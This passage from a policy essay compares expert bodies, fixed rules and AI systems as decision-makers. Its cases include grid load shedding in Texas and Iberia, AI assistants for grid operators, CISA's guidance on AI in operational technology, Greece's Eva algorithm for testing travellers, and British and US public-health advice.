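An EU regulation from 2017 sets the outline of these schemes. In continental Europe, they must disconnect roughly 45% of demand in at least six steps as the frequency falls from 49 to 48 Hz. Each national grid operator draws up the detailed plan after consulting the distribution companies and the regulator, and the regulator normally has to approve the list of users who get priority. That list contains the plan's political choices, and it may be years old by the time the relays act.

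The settings also go out of date. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, reports that over the past five years load shedding has increasingly disconnected less demand than engineers expected. One reason is the growth of small generators such as rooftop solar panels. If a district uses 10 MW and its panels produce 8 MW, disconnecting it saves the grid only 2 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. Many operators used to check the available load shedding once a year or less, but some now display it continuously in their control rooms.

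### Texas, February 2021

Early on 15 February 2021, during extreme cold, power stations across Texas were failing while demand was close to a record. At 1:20 a.m., operators at ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered local utilities to disconnect 1,000 MW of demand, and soon afterwards another 1,000 MW, but generators kept failing and the frequency continued to fall. According to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards (NERC), once the frequency fell below a critical level, the operators had nine minutes before protective relays could disconnect about 17,000 MW of generators, which could have blacked out the entire ERCOT grid. They restored the frequency after a little more than four minutes.

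The frequency fell to a low of 59.3 Hz, according to Coleman's NERC presentation *2021 Cold Weather*. Automatic load shedding starts at about that level in Texas, so the operators stopped the fall by hand just as the relays were about to take over. They had no time to consult the governor and little reason to, since a total blackout would have been worse for everyone.

Deciding who should be without power was different, because the shedding lasted 70.5 hours. It peaked at 20,000 MW on the evening of 15 February, 29% of the record winter demand set the previous evening. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC counted at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the power cuts, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The state health department later counted 246 deaths from the storm.

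ERCOT decided how much demand to cut and gave each local utility a share. The utilities chose which circuits to disconnect. They generally tried to exempt circuits that supplied hospitals and other critical users, and planned to rotate the cuts among the rest so that nobody would be without power for long.

Rotation becomes difficult when the cuts are this large. Suppose exempt circuits carry 30% of demand, and operators have to leave another 25% connected so that the automatic relays can cut it if the frequency falls again. To shed 29% of demand from the remaining 45%, a utility has to keep almost two-thirds of those circuits off at any given time. Even with perfect rotation, a household on one of them has heating for about one hour in three, while a household that shares a circuit with a hospital has it all day.

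Some of the exemptions were also wrong. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and many Texas power stations burn gas, so cutting power to gas facilities can cause more power stations to fail. ERCOT did not anticipate this, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by MMUA, an association of Minnesota utilities. Nobody knows how much difference these cuts made, because many critical gas facilities had never been identified as such. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

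A legislature could have settled much of this beforehand. It could have required gas companies to register their critical sites, which Texas did a few months later, or set a limit on how long any household should go without power in freezing weather. To meet a limit, utilities would have needed more switches to divide their circuits into smaller parts, and legislators had years to decide whether that was worth the expense.

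They also had warnings. This was the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had endangered the region's grid, and federal investigators had recommended better winter protection after the 2011 event. Across the affected states, 81% of the freeze-related generator failures in 2021 happened at temperatures the generators were supposedly designed to withstand. By the time the operators had to act, it was too late for cheaper measures such as winter protection.

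### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, excessive voltage caused the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal to collapse, even though automatic load shedding operated in both countries. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the event in *28 April 2025 Blackout* as the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind.

Frequency is normally almost the same across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while long lines that carry little current produce reactive power and raise the voltage.

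Voltages in Spain had been swinging all morning. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17 about 2,000 MW of generation, mostly solar and wind in the south-west, disconnected in three stages. These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they stopped. More generators then disconnected to prevent damage from the high voltage, which raised it further. The frequency began to fall, and Spain lost its connections to France and Morocco. By 12:33:30 the grid had no power. Spain had restored 99.95% of supply by seven the next morning.

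The frequency fell through all six load-shedding steps for ordinary demand in 1.4 seconds. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, found that load shedding had worked correctly on the high-voltage network but did not have the information to judge the local networks. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official European investigation, explains that load shedding could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. It may have made things worse, because disconnecting customers reduces the current on the lines, which raises the voltage. The Spanish government's investigators thought this had probably happened, and found voltages still more than 20% above normal after the last step.

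The engineers who designed the scheme assumed that a falling frequency meant too little generation and that disconnecting customers would help. This is usually true, but a relay that measures only frequency cannot detect when it isn't, so the grid needed a separate defence against high voltage. ENTSO-E's panel recommends updating the automatic defences to handle fast voltage changes.

Much of Spain's voltage control was still manual. One of the main ways to lower voltage is to connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and operators had to do this by hand. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors during earlier swings, when the voltage was too low, and could not reconnect them in time. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. It notes that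 the French operator has automated about half of its equipment of this type. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped to prevent a collapse.

Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review and have an interest in how much blame falls on generators rather than the grid operator. But ENTSO-E's panel reached much the same conclusion about manual switching. It also found that some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Most wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, because Spanish rules required them to keep it in a fixed ratio to their output.

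EPRI also listened to recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica's control room and Endesa's distribution network. The grid operators knew that the south had too few power stations that could control voltage. They said the market's merit order, which ranks power stations by price, was an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether they thought they were allowed to depart from it. Operators who doubt that they have discretion are unlikely to use it, and a mandate can remove that doubt by specifying when safety takes priority over cost.

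### What AI does in control rooms

The relays in Texas and Spain follow fixed rules. AI systems on power grids mostly do other work, at the lower levels of delegation. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, surveys how AI is used across critical infrastructure. Learned models detect early signs of faults, predict when a machine will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Companies mainly use language models in their business offices, away from the equipment. Some modern local controllers are the main exception to this advisory role. They run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state.

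Language models are now moving closer to the control room. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), a presentation from March, describes an assistant called aLLarMa that helps operators interpret alarms. For example, an operator can ask in plain English for all the voltage alarms at a substation and get a table, a diagram and an explanation. The latest version also suggests basic actions.

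EPRI keeps the grid data separate from the language model and claims that this design eliminates made-up answers. The presentation gives no error rates to support the claim. It also reports no results from a working control room, so there is little basis yet for judging whether operators make better decisions with the assistant.

A second EPRI tool, Raphson, works outside the control room but may matter more for automatic decisions. An engineer gives it an objective, and a group of AI agents draws up a plan for approval, runs simulations and writes a report. EPRI is testing Raphson on studies of protective relays and plans an agent that checks and updates relay settings. If engineers approved hundreds of these settings without reading them, the AI system would in effect be choosing the settings, even though the engineers kept formal authority over them.

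### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It covers *operational technology*, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment works and power stations. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure.

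The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property, not computer security. Their main reason is that a language model can invent a plausible but false reading or explanation, and an operator who believes it may damage equipment or endanger people.

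They are less strict about other machine learning. Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. Unless a person is involved, owners should limit AI's active control of equipment, partly because a fault can escalate before operators notice it and partly because an AI system may respond too slowly for the equipment it controls. Owners should also set performance limits in advance, below which control returns to conventional automation or to people. Staff need to keep practising manual operation, or they will lose the skills they need when the AI system fails.

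An AI system with a permanent connection into a control network gives intruders another way in. The agencies therefore prefer setups in which the control network can send data to the AI system but the AI system cannot send anything back. This suits a model that predicts when a generator will need repair, but it would rule out one that has to operate switches.

### The case for more automation

In its review, EPRI instead argues that control-room tools and training are gradually becoming inadequate because grids are more complex and fail with less warning. Experienced operators learned their instincts on grids dominated by large rotating machines, and those instincts are less reliable when electronics control much of the generation. EPRI also concludes that switching equipment by hand is ineffective for managing fast changes in voltage. On 28 April 2025, the first and last of the three large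 disconnections were 20 seconds apart, and a person could hardly have diagnosed the problem in that time, let alone corrected it.

This conflicts with the agencies' advice less than it seems to. EPRI's recommendation for shunt reactors is mostly a fixed rule, under which local controllers connect a reactor when the voltage is too high and disconnect it when the voltage is too low. Engineers can work out in advance what such a controller will do at any voltage. The Iberian blackout is therefore good evidence for more automation, but it provides little evidence about whether that automation should use machine learning.

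The argument for AI is stronger where a fixed rule cannot take enough into account. The amount of demand behind each relay changes with the weather and the time of day, and several operators have already made their load shedding more adaptive. A learned model could forecast each district's demand and propose new settings every hour. Ordinary software could then reject any proposal that would cut power to a hospital or leave too little demand available to shed. The relays would still act in a fraction of a second, and a bad forecast could do only limited harm.

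Sceptics can reply that a learned model is least reliable in conditions unlike its training data, which is when grid operators most need help. Europe had never had a blackout like the one in 2025, so records of past blackouts would not have prepared a model for it. But the existing rules and operators did not cope with it either. Engineers can at least test a model on simulated events that have never happened. The simulation has to be accurate, though, and ENTSO-E and EPRI both found that people had lacked a good picture of some of the equipment involved, including small solar generators on local networks.

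More accurate language models would weaken the agencies' point about invented answers, but their concerns about speed, auditing and new routes for attackers would still apply. A language model would also still be a poor choice for a task that a voltage sensor and a switch can do in a fraction of a second.

### When people have to obey the machine

Aviation has gone further than electricity in telling people to follow automatic instructions. Most airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to come dangerously close, usually within 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

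On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Russian crew received an instruction to climb from TCAS, their automatic collision-avoidance system, but an air traffic controller, who did not know this, told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their own TCAS instruction, which was also to descend. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. Investigators found several causes, including poor staffing at the control centre and unclear rules about which instruction took priority. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

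TCAS formally only issues recommendations, since the pilot still flies the plane, but in practice it makes the decision because the pilot has a duty to comply and no time to investigate. This duty makes sense because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, and a crew that uses its own judgment can defeat the other crew's correct response. A false alarm also does little harm, usually causing only a brief change of altitude.

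A newer system, ACAS X, comes closer to AI. Its developers assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alarms, and a computer calculated the best instruction for a very large number of possible situations. Nobody wrote the individual instructions, but the resulting table stays fixed in flight, and engineers tested it on millions of simulated encounters before any aircraft used it.

Nuclear reactors similarly shut down automatically, without operator approval, when measurements such as pressure or power pass preset limits. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling also started automatically, but operators misread the state of the reactor and reduced the flow of water, and about half of the core melted.

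In each of these cases the machine has a narrow goal, such as keeping two aircraft apart or a reactor cool. Engineers can use a physical test to check whether it works, without first agreeing on what is fair. And people set the limits of its action beforehand, when they had time to argue about them. Frequency relays meet all three conditions, although the Iberian blackout shows that the limits may not cover every way a system can fail. The order in which districts lose power can meet only the third condition. Engineers can measure how many megawatts they save by disconnecting a district, but not whether they should have disconnected a different one.

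## Public health emergencies: expert advice, targeted testing and lockdowns

A pandemic, like a failing power grid, requires some decisions that people can check by measurement and others about who should bear a loss. In the summer of 2020, Greece used an algorithm to choose which arriving travellers to test for Covid-19. In Britain, ministers themselves decided whether to order a lockdown.

### How Greece chose whom to test

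Greece reopened its borders to tourists with far fewer tests than travellers. New laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months to obtain, so the government hired capacity at 32 public and private laboratories. It first planned to test arrivals at random, but then worked with the researchers Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, who designed a system called Eva. The system ran at all 40 points of entry from August to the end of October. Their paper, *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, explains how it worked.

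Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arriving, giving its country and region of origin and the travellers' ages and sexes. Once a week, Eva used these details and recent test results to sort travellers into types. It used LASSO regression, a statistical method that keeps the few characteristics that help predict a result and drops the rest. Travellers from Madrid, for example, could become a separate type.

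Eva then estimated each type's infection rate every day. This was difficult because only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected and some countries sent very few people. If one of 50 travellers from a small country tests positive, the raw rate is 2%, ten times the average, but a single case may be chance. Eva used *empirical Bayes*, which moves an estimate towards the average when there is little evidence for it. In a simplified version, every type starts with the equivalent of 2 positives in 1,000 earlier tests. Adding 1 positive in 50 tests makes 3 in 1,050, or about 0.3%. A type with 20 positives in 1,000 tests has the same raw rate, but its estimate is 22 in 2,000, or 1.1%, because it is based on many more tests.

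The last step was to allocate the tests. Eva gave each type a score that rose with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. A type with a moderate estimate and few recent tests could therefore rank above one with a slightly higher, well-established estimate. Testing only the types with the highest estimates would have found the most infections that day, but within days Eva would have had no recent results for the other types and could have missed an outbreak among them. Mathematicians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines and can learn a machine's odds only by playing it.

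Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, so Eva might have ordered more tests for a little-known type of traveller while the previous day's samples were still being processed. To avoid this, it treated pending tests as if they had already produced the expected results, which reduced the uncertainty without changing the estimate. Selected travellers gave a sample and isolated until the result arrived, and Eva used the results in its next estimates.

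Each day in August and September, Eva handled forms from about 41,800 households and allocated about 5,400 tests. Roughly one in six arriving households had a test.

### How much better than random testing?

The table shows how many asymptomatic infected travellers Eva found for every one that each alternative method would have found with the same number of tests. The last three methods test more travellers from countries with worse official statistics.

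| Alternative method | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Cases per head in the country of origin | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Deaths per head | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Share of tests that are positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Nobody ran these alternatives alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues had to estimate their results. They used *inverse propensity weighting*, which gives more weight to cases that Eva was unlikely to find. Suppose 1,000 travellers of type A and 1,000 of type B arrive. Eva tests 400 of type A and finds 12 infections, and tests 100 of type B and finds 1. Each type A case represents 2.5 infected travellers and the type B case represents 10, so about 40 of the 2,000 are infected. Using the same 500 tests at random would reach a quarter of the travellers and find about 10 infections. Eva found 13, or 1.3 times as many.

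This method does not need a theory of how the virus spreads, but it does require Eva to test some travellers of every type. The tests Eva used for learning therefore also helped outsiders judge its performance. However, one case among travellers of a rarely tested type can change the result considerably.

Fewer travellers arrived in October, so the share tested rose from about 18% to 31% and Eva's advantage shrank. Choosing whom to test matters less as that share rises, and would have made no difference if Greece had tested everyone.

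Official statistics poorly predicted infection rates among travellers. Bastani and colleagues used two weeks of public data on cases, deaths and testing to predict whether more than 0.5% of a country's travellers were infected. Given one country above that level and one below it, their models ranked the two correctly only 50–52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Allowing for fixed differences between countries raised this to 62%. Reported cases also typically lagged nine days behind infections among travellers. The infection rates used to judge the models were Eva's own estimates, so this is not an independent check.

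Eva's designers also evaluated it, and they measured infected travellers found at the border rather than illness prevented in Greece. The 85% gain over random testing is still large, and the smaller gain over testing guided by official statistics is probably the better measure of what the learning added, since both methods need the same forms and laboratories.

### What Greek officials kept

An algorithm alone chose which travellers to test, but officials set the limits. The health authorities decided how many tests each port could carry out. A national committee of experts allowed laboratories to pool samples from five people and retest them individually only if the pool was positive. At an infection rate of 0.2%, pooling takes about 1.05 tests on average for every five people. The committee rejected larger pools and rapid tests because it doubted their accuracy.

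The Covid-19 taskforce and the government also kept the final say on which countries to *grey-list*, though Eva made recommendations. Travellers from a grey-listed country needed a negative test before they came. Tests were expensive and hard to get that summer, and grey-listing a country cut non-essential travel from it by about 39%. Officials eventually grey-listed ten countries. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting early on Eva's warnings kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7% of the number identified at the border using Eva.

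In theory, officials could have set a decision threshold and let Eva apply it. An infection rate of 0.5% usually prompted a discussion, but officials would not commit to a fixed cut-off because they wanted to consider other factors. Grey-listing was diplomatically sensitive, and they had to weigh infections against lost tourism income.

The designers met the government's Covid-19 committee twice a week. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, says that they chose methods whose reasoning non-specialists could follow, partly to earn officials' trust. Nobody yet knew some basic facts about the virus, and epidemiologists had to be able to correct the system when they learned something missing from its data.

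### "Following the science" in Britain

The UK government's main source of scientific advice was SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions, Hallett (2025) judged SAGE's work to be of high quality. Much of her criticism concerns what ministers asked SAGE for and how they presented its advice.

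Even a government that only wants advice has to explain what the advice is for. Ministers did not clearly state their objectives or say which measures they would refuse to consider. John Edmunds, one of the epidemic modellers, told the inquiry that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because he did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. As a result, ministers had less information about lockdowns in early March 2020.

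SAGE gave ministers a single agreed view, recorded in its minutes. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, objected that this left out minority opinions and steered ministers towards one course of action. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask the senior advisers which one to believe, and would end up relying on one person. Hallett mostly agreed with Van-Tam, but she wants future minutes to state how confident the group is, explain the main uncertainties and list options.

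Politicians also misunderstood some of the advice, mistaking scenarios, which describe what could happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts of what probably would happen. In October 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for making bad predictions.

Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told the inquiry that he had realised by the end of February that only elected politicians could settle the moral and political dilemmas. Northern Ireland's health minister, Robin Swann, said the phrase did not place too much responsibility on scientists, because politicians considered the advice and then made the decisions. Hallett concluded that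 the phrase obscured ministers' accountability and hid disagreements among scientists. She thinks it may also have contributed to the abuse of advisers. Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, needed police protection for nine months.

The phrase made a recommendation sound like a delegated decision, so people who objected to school closures could easily believe that unelected scientists had ordered them.

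### The missing economic and social analysis

SAGE's remit did not include the economic effects of the virus or the restrictions, and no equivalent body covered them. The BBC reported that infectious disease specialists dominated SAGE and that the government had no formal way to assess harm to education or mental health.

The Treasury was supposed to provide the economic analysis. It estimated the effects of some individual measures, such as how closing schools would stop parents from working, but it never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown or of not having one. In September 2020 a briefing for the Chancellor called a proposed short lockdown "catastrophic" without analysing what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising. The following month Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

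Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said a meaningful estimate was impossible. Nobody knew how the virus would affect the economy or how people would behave, and many might have stayed at home without an order. Epidemic modellers faced the same serious difficulty and still produced scenarios. Hallett concluded that the Treasury was too confident in its own abilities and should have used outside experts more.

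Scotland did somewhat better at setting out the trade-offs. From April 2020 its government used a framework of four kinds of harm, which included economic and social damage as well as illness. But Hallett's report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found little substantial economic modelling in any of the four governments, and said that none of them sufficiently examined the effects on vulnerable people or on children out of school.

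### What did a week's delay cost?

Advisory restrictions began on 16 March 2020, and Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000, or 48%. It also concludes that earlier advisory restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

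The Office for Statistics Regulation's letter *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (February 2026) criticises the inquiry's executive summary for saying that modelling had "established" the 48% figure, which comes from a model by researchers at Imperial College London. More importantly, the regulator confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the model also started the advisory restrictions a week earlier. The 23,000 figure therefore measures the effect of bringing forward both the advisory restrictions and the compulsory lockdown. The regulator did not question the inquiry's conclusions. The inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepts that "established" was too definitive but says the finding about timing rested on all the evidence.

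Other critics reject the finding itself. UnHerd (2025) called the 48% figure not credible and cited a review that found lockdowns had reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average. It also cited a study in *Health Economics* in which countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. Comparisons like these can make effective restrictions look useless, because governments often impose restrictions when they expect a bad outbreak. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of treating speculative modelling as settled fact. The regulator's letter supports them on the wording of the summary.

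Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) raise a more specific challenge, pointing out that deaths had peaked by 10 April 2020, earlier than policymakers expected. People who died of Covid-19 had typically caught it about three weeks or more earlier, so infections may well have started to fall before the lockdown began. If so, voluntary changes in behaviour had already achieved much of what the lockdown was meant to do.

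When infections double every three or four days, waiting a week roughly quadruples them, so acting sooner in some form would probably have saved many lives. People mainly disagree about how much of that benefit required a legal order, and the evidence on this is much weaker.

The inquiry's reasoning also has a gap. Hallett criticised ministers for not examining the wider harms of a lockdown, but before her own inquiry had reported on the economy, children and society, she concluded that they should have imposed one sooner. Her best defence is that an earlier lockdown might have been shorter and so reduced both deaths and the other harms. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it with the kind of analysis she wanted from the Treasury.

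### Recommendations and the government's response

Five of the inquiry's nineteen recommendations concern expert advice. One applies to Northern Ireland, where the chief medical officer also helped to manage the health department. Hallett wants the post to be purely advisory, so that ministers from other departments can rely on its independence. The table shows the other four recommendations and the answers in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (March 2026).

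| Recommendation | UK government's answer |
|---|---|
| Invite Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start | Already in the guidance; SAGE's chair decides who may take part and who only observes |
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls | Will improve the existing register in 2026, but only "explore" open calls |
| Publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible | Agrees with the aim, but the government of the day would weigh the risks |
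| Give advisers clear terms, pay for long commitments, and support | Will update the terms by 2027 and write guidance on compensation |

The government says it "broadly agrees" with the inquiry, but its response on publishing advice is weaker than the recommendation. It would let ministers withhold advice if they thought releasing it could cause harm, so ministers who had rejected the advice would then decide whether the public should see it. The government also declined to make children's rights assessments a legal requirement because it feared they would become a mechanical exercise.

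Hallett's call for better economic modelling was not one of the nineteen formal recommendations, so the government does not address it directly in its response. It says only that it has passed her other findings to policy teams. A later inquiry report will cover the economic response.

### Who decides elsewhere

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a *public health emergency of international concern*. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, the Director-General must first consult a committee of outside experts and the country where the outbreak is happening. The committee was divided over Covid-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. It met again on 30 January and recommended a declaration, which the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the same day. In July 2022 he declared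 an emergency over mpox, although committee members opposed it by nine to six.

The declaration gives one unelected official a lot of power to draw attention to an outbreak, but governments may ignore the recommendations that come with it, and it does not close schools or borders. Countries could agree to delegate this power because they kept the decisions that impose most of the burdens. Many governments did little in the weeks after the January declaration, so it had a limited effect.

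Sweden's Public Health Agency had much more influence over national policy. The Swedish constitution prevents ministers from telling an agency how to decide an individual case, and ministries are small, so governments are used to relying on agencies for expertise. The agency and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, favoured voluntary measures. Sweden limited public gatherings and moved older pupils to remote learning, but kept schools open for younger children and never ordered people to stay at home. The constitution did not require the government to accept this advice, and the government could have proposed stricter laws sooner.

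An official commission concluded in 2022 that Sweden had been right to rely mainly on voluntary measures but should have done more in February and March 2020. It criticised the government for depending too heavily on one agency and for failing to lead. Sweden had many more Covid deaths per person in 2020 than Norway, Finland or Denmark, but several estimates put its excess mortality for 2020 to 2022 among the lowest in Europe. These results do not show whether experts or politicians make better decisions about lockdowns, because experts in neighbouring countries gave different advice.

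### From disease control to housing

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used its powers over infectious disease to stop landlords from evicting tenants. In March 2020, Congress had temporarily banned evictions from some rented homes. After that ban expired, the CDC issued a broader one in September, which Congress later extended by a month. The CDC argued that evicted tenants would move into shelters or crowd in with relatives, and so spread the virus.

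The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its eviction ban on a 1944 law that lets it make rules it considers necessary to stop diseases from spreading between states. The law gives examples such as fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the ban by six votes to three in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority said that the examples were direct ways of stopping disease, and that Congress would have to clearly authorise such a far-reaching measure. Justice Breyer's dissent argued that the law's wording was broad enough to allow the ban and that the Court should not have ended it while infections were rising.

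The CDC's factual argument was reasonable, because evictions probably spread the virus. But almost anything that affects how people live, work or travel also affects the spread of disease. A mandate to do whatever is necessary for one goal can therefore extend to housing, schooling and employment, where many other goals matter. The eviction ban made landlords wait for their rent, including some who were not rich. Congress could have decided who should bear that cost. It did provide more than $46 billion in rental assistance, but much of the money was slow to arrive.

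### The US vaccine committee

Since 1964 a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, has advised the CDC on which vaccines Americans should receive. The CDC's director formally makes the decision, but for decades directors nearly always accepted the committee's advice. Federal law also ties insurance coverage to its recommendations, and a programme that supplies free vaccines to about half of American children uses its list.

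In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccine policy, dismissed all seventeen members of the committee. He said that it had persistent conflicts of interest and approved almost every vaccine put before it, and that replacing every member was necessary to restore public trust. He also complained that the previous administration's late appointments would have prevented the new administration from choosing a majority of the members until 2028.

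Medical associations and the dismissed members replied that the committee already required members to disclose conflicts of interest and abstain from related votes. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of members reporting conflicts fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Critics also objected that several of Kennedy's replacements were known for opposing Covid vaccines or had little experience in the field.

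The new committee soon changed long-standing advice. In 2025 it voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, made Covid vaccination a matter of individual choice, and stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for all babies. In January 2026 the administration, without a committee vote, cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating all children. It said this brought the country's recommendations closer to those of countries such as Denmark and would rebuild trust. Paediatricians answered that Denmark has different disease risks and universal health care, and that no new safety evidence justified the change.

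The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the January changes, suspended thirteen of Kennedy's appointments and put the new committee's votes on hold. He found that the government had probably broken the law on how it must choose and use advisory committees. The administration said it would challenge the ruling. Groups of states and medical associations had begun to issue their own vaccine recommendations, so parents could get different official advice depending on where they lived.

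The committee's independence had depended mostly on custom. Its members had fixed terms but lacked the legal protection against removal that US courts have been considering for the heads of some agencies. Custom was enough while both parties broadly supported vaccination. The pandemic made vaccine mandates a partisan issue, and a health secretary who rejected the old consensus then had both a reason and the power to replace the committee's members.

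Kennedy's supporters can fairly say that an elected administration should be able to change health policy. But he could have openly rejected the old committee's advice and given his reasons, and the public would have seen both the experts' recommendation and his decision to overrule it. When a politician replaces the experts with people who are likely to agree, the new policy still looks like expert advice, and it is harder to tell who made the choice.

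### Why testing was easier to delegate

Greek officials gave Eva a goal that hardly anyone disputed, and they had already decided how much to spend and what would happen to people who tested positive. British ministers had not decided how much schooling and income to give up for fewer deaths, and they lacked good estimates of those losses.

Eva also made thousands of similar choices a day and received the results within 48 hours, so it could soon correct a mistake. Britain had only three national lockdowns, each in different circumstances, and experts still disagree about what the first one achieved. An expert body or an AI system deciding on lockdowns would have had very little experience to learn from, and lifting a mistaken lockdown would not have given pupils back the months of school they had missed.

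Eva also placed a much smaller burden on each person than a lockdown did. A traveller it selected had to take a test and isolate for a day or two, whereas lockdowns closed businesses and separated families for months. Eva may also have caused little controversy because many of the people it selected were foreign tourists, who could not vote in Greece. If it had chosen which Greek neighbourhoods to test and isolate, it would probably have faced much more opposition, even with equally good results.

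Parts of a lockdown decision can still be delegated, as Greece delegated testing. For example, an expert body or a learned model could decide where to send mobile testing units. Greek officials kept control of grey-listing, and British ministers had to keep control of lockdowns, because both decisions involved weighing illness against people's livelihoods. The Greek officials could use Eva's estimates to see how many travellers were infected, but they had to judge for themselves how much lost tourism to accept.

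## Choosing between an expert body, a fixed rule and an AI system

Greece used a learned system to choose which travellers to test, power grids rely on relays with fixed settings, and most rich countries let a committee set interest rates. It would be hard to use one of these in place of another, because a committee could not pick thousands of travellers every day and a relay has no way to judge whether higher gas prices will spread to wages.

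The table compares the three kinds of delegate in typical cases. The AI column covers both small models built for one task and general language models, which differ a good deal from each other.

| | Expert body | Fixed rule | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can respond to events nobody foresaw | Depends on what its authors foresaw | High where people can check the answers; uneven on open-ended judgment |
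| Speed | Hours to weeks | A fraction of a second | Milliseconds for a small model; minutes or hours for a language model on a long task |
| Consistency | Changes with the members | Complete | May change after an update or a rewording |
| Giving reasons | Minutes and testimony, which may omit real motives | The rule itself is the reason | Fluent reasons on request, which may not match what produced the answer |
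| Incentives | Career and reputation | None | None of its own that a salary or dismissal could affect; its supplier wants sales |
| Monitoring | Results, votes and questioning | Anyone can redo the calculation | Complete records are possible, but the inner workings are hard to interpret |
| Removal | Slow if members have fixed terms | Amend the rule | Quick, unless nobody else can still do the job |
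| Security | Bribes, threats and leaks | False readings or altered settings | False data, altered software and instructions hidden in text |
| Failing together | Members can make different mistakes | Every copy makes the same mistake | Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake |

Similar mistakes matter because voting cannot correct them. Suppose each of nine committee members has a 70% chance of picking the better of two interest rates. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will pick the better rate 90% of the time. Nine copies of a model that always make the same mistakes will be right only 70% of the time. Real committee members read the same staff forecasts and influence one another, so their advantage is smaller. But a single dissenter can still alert the others to a problem.

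### Setting interest rates by formula

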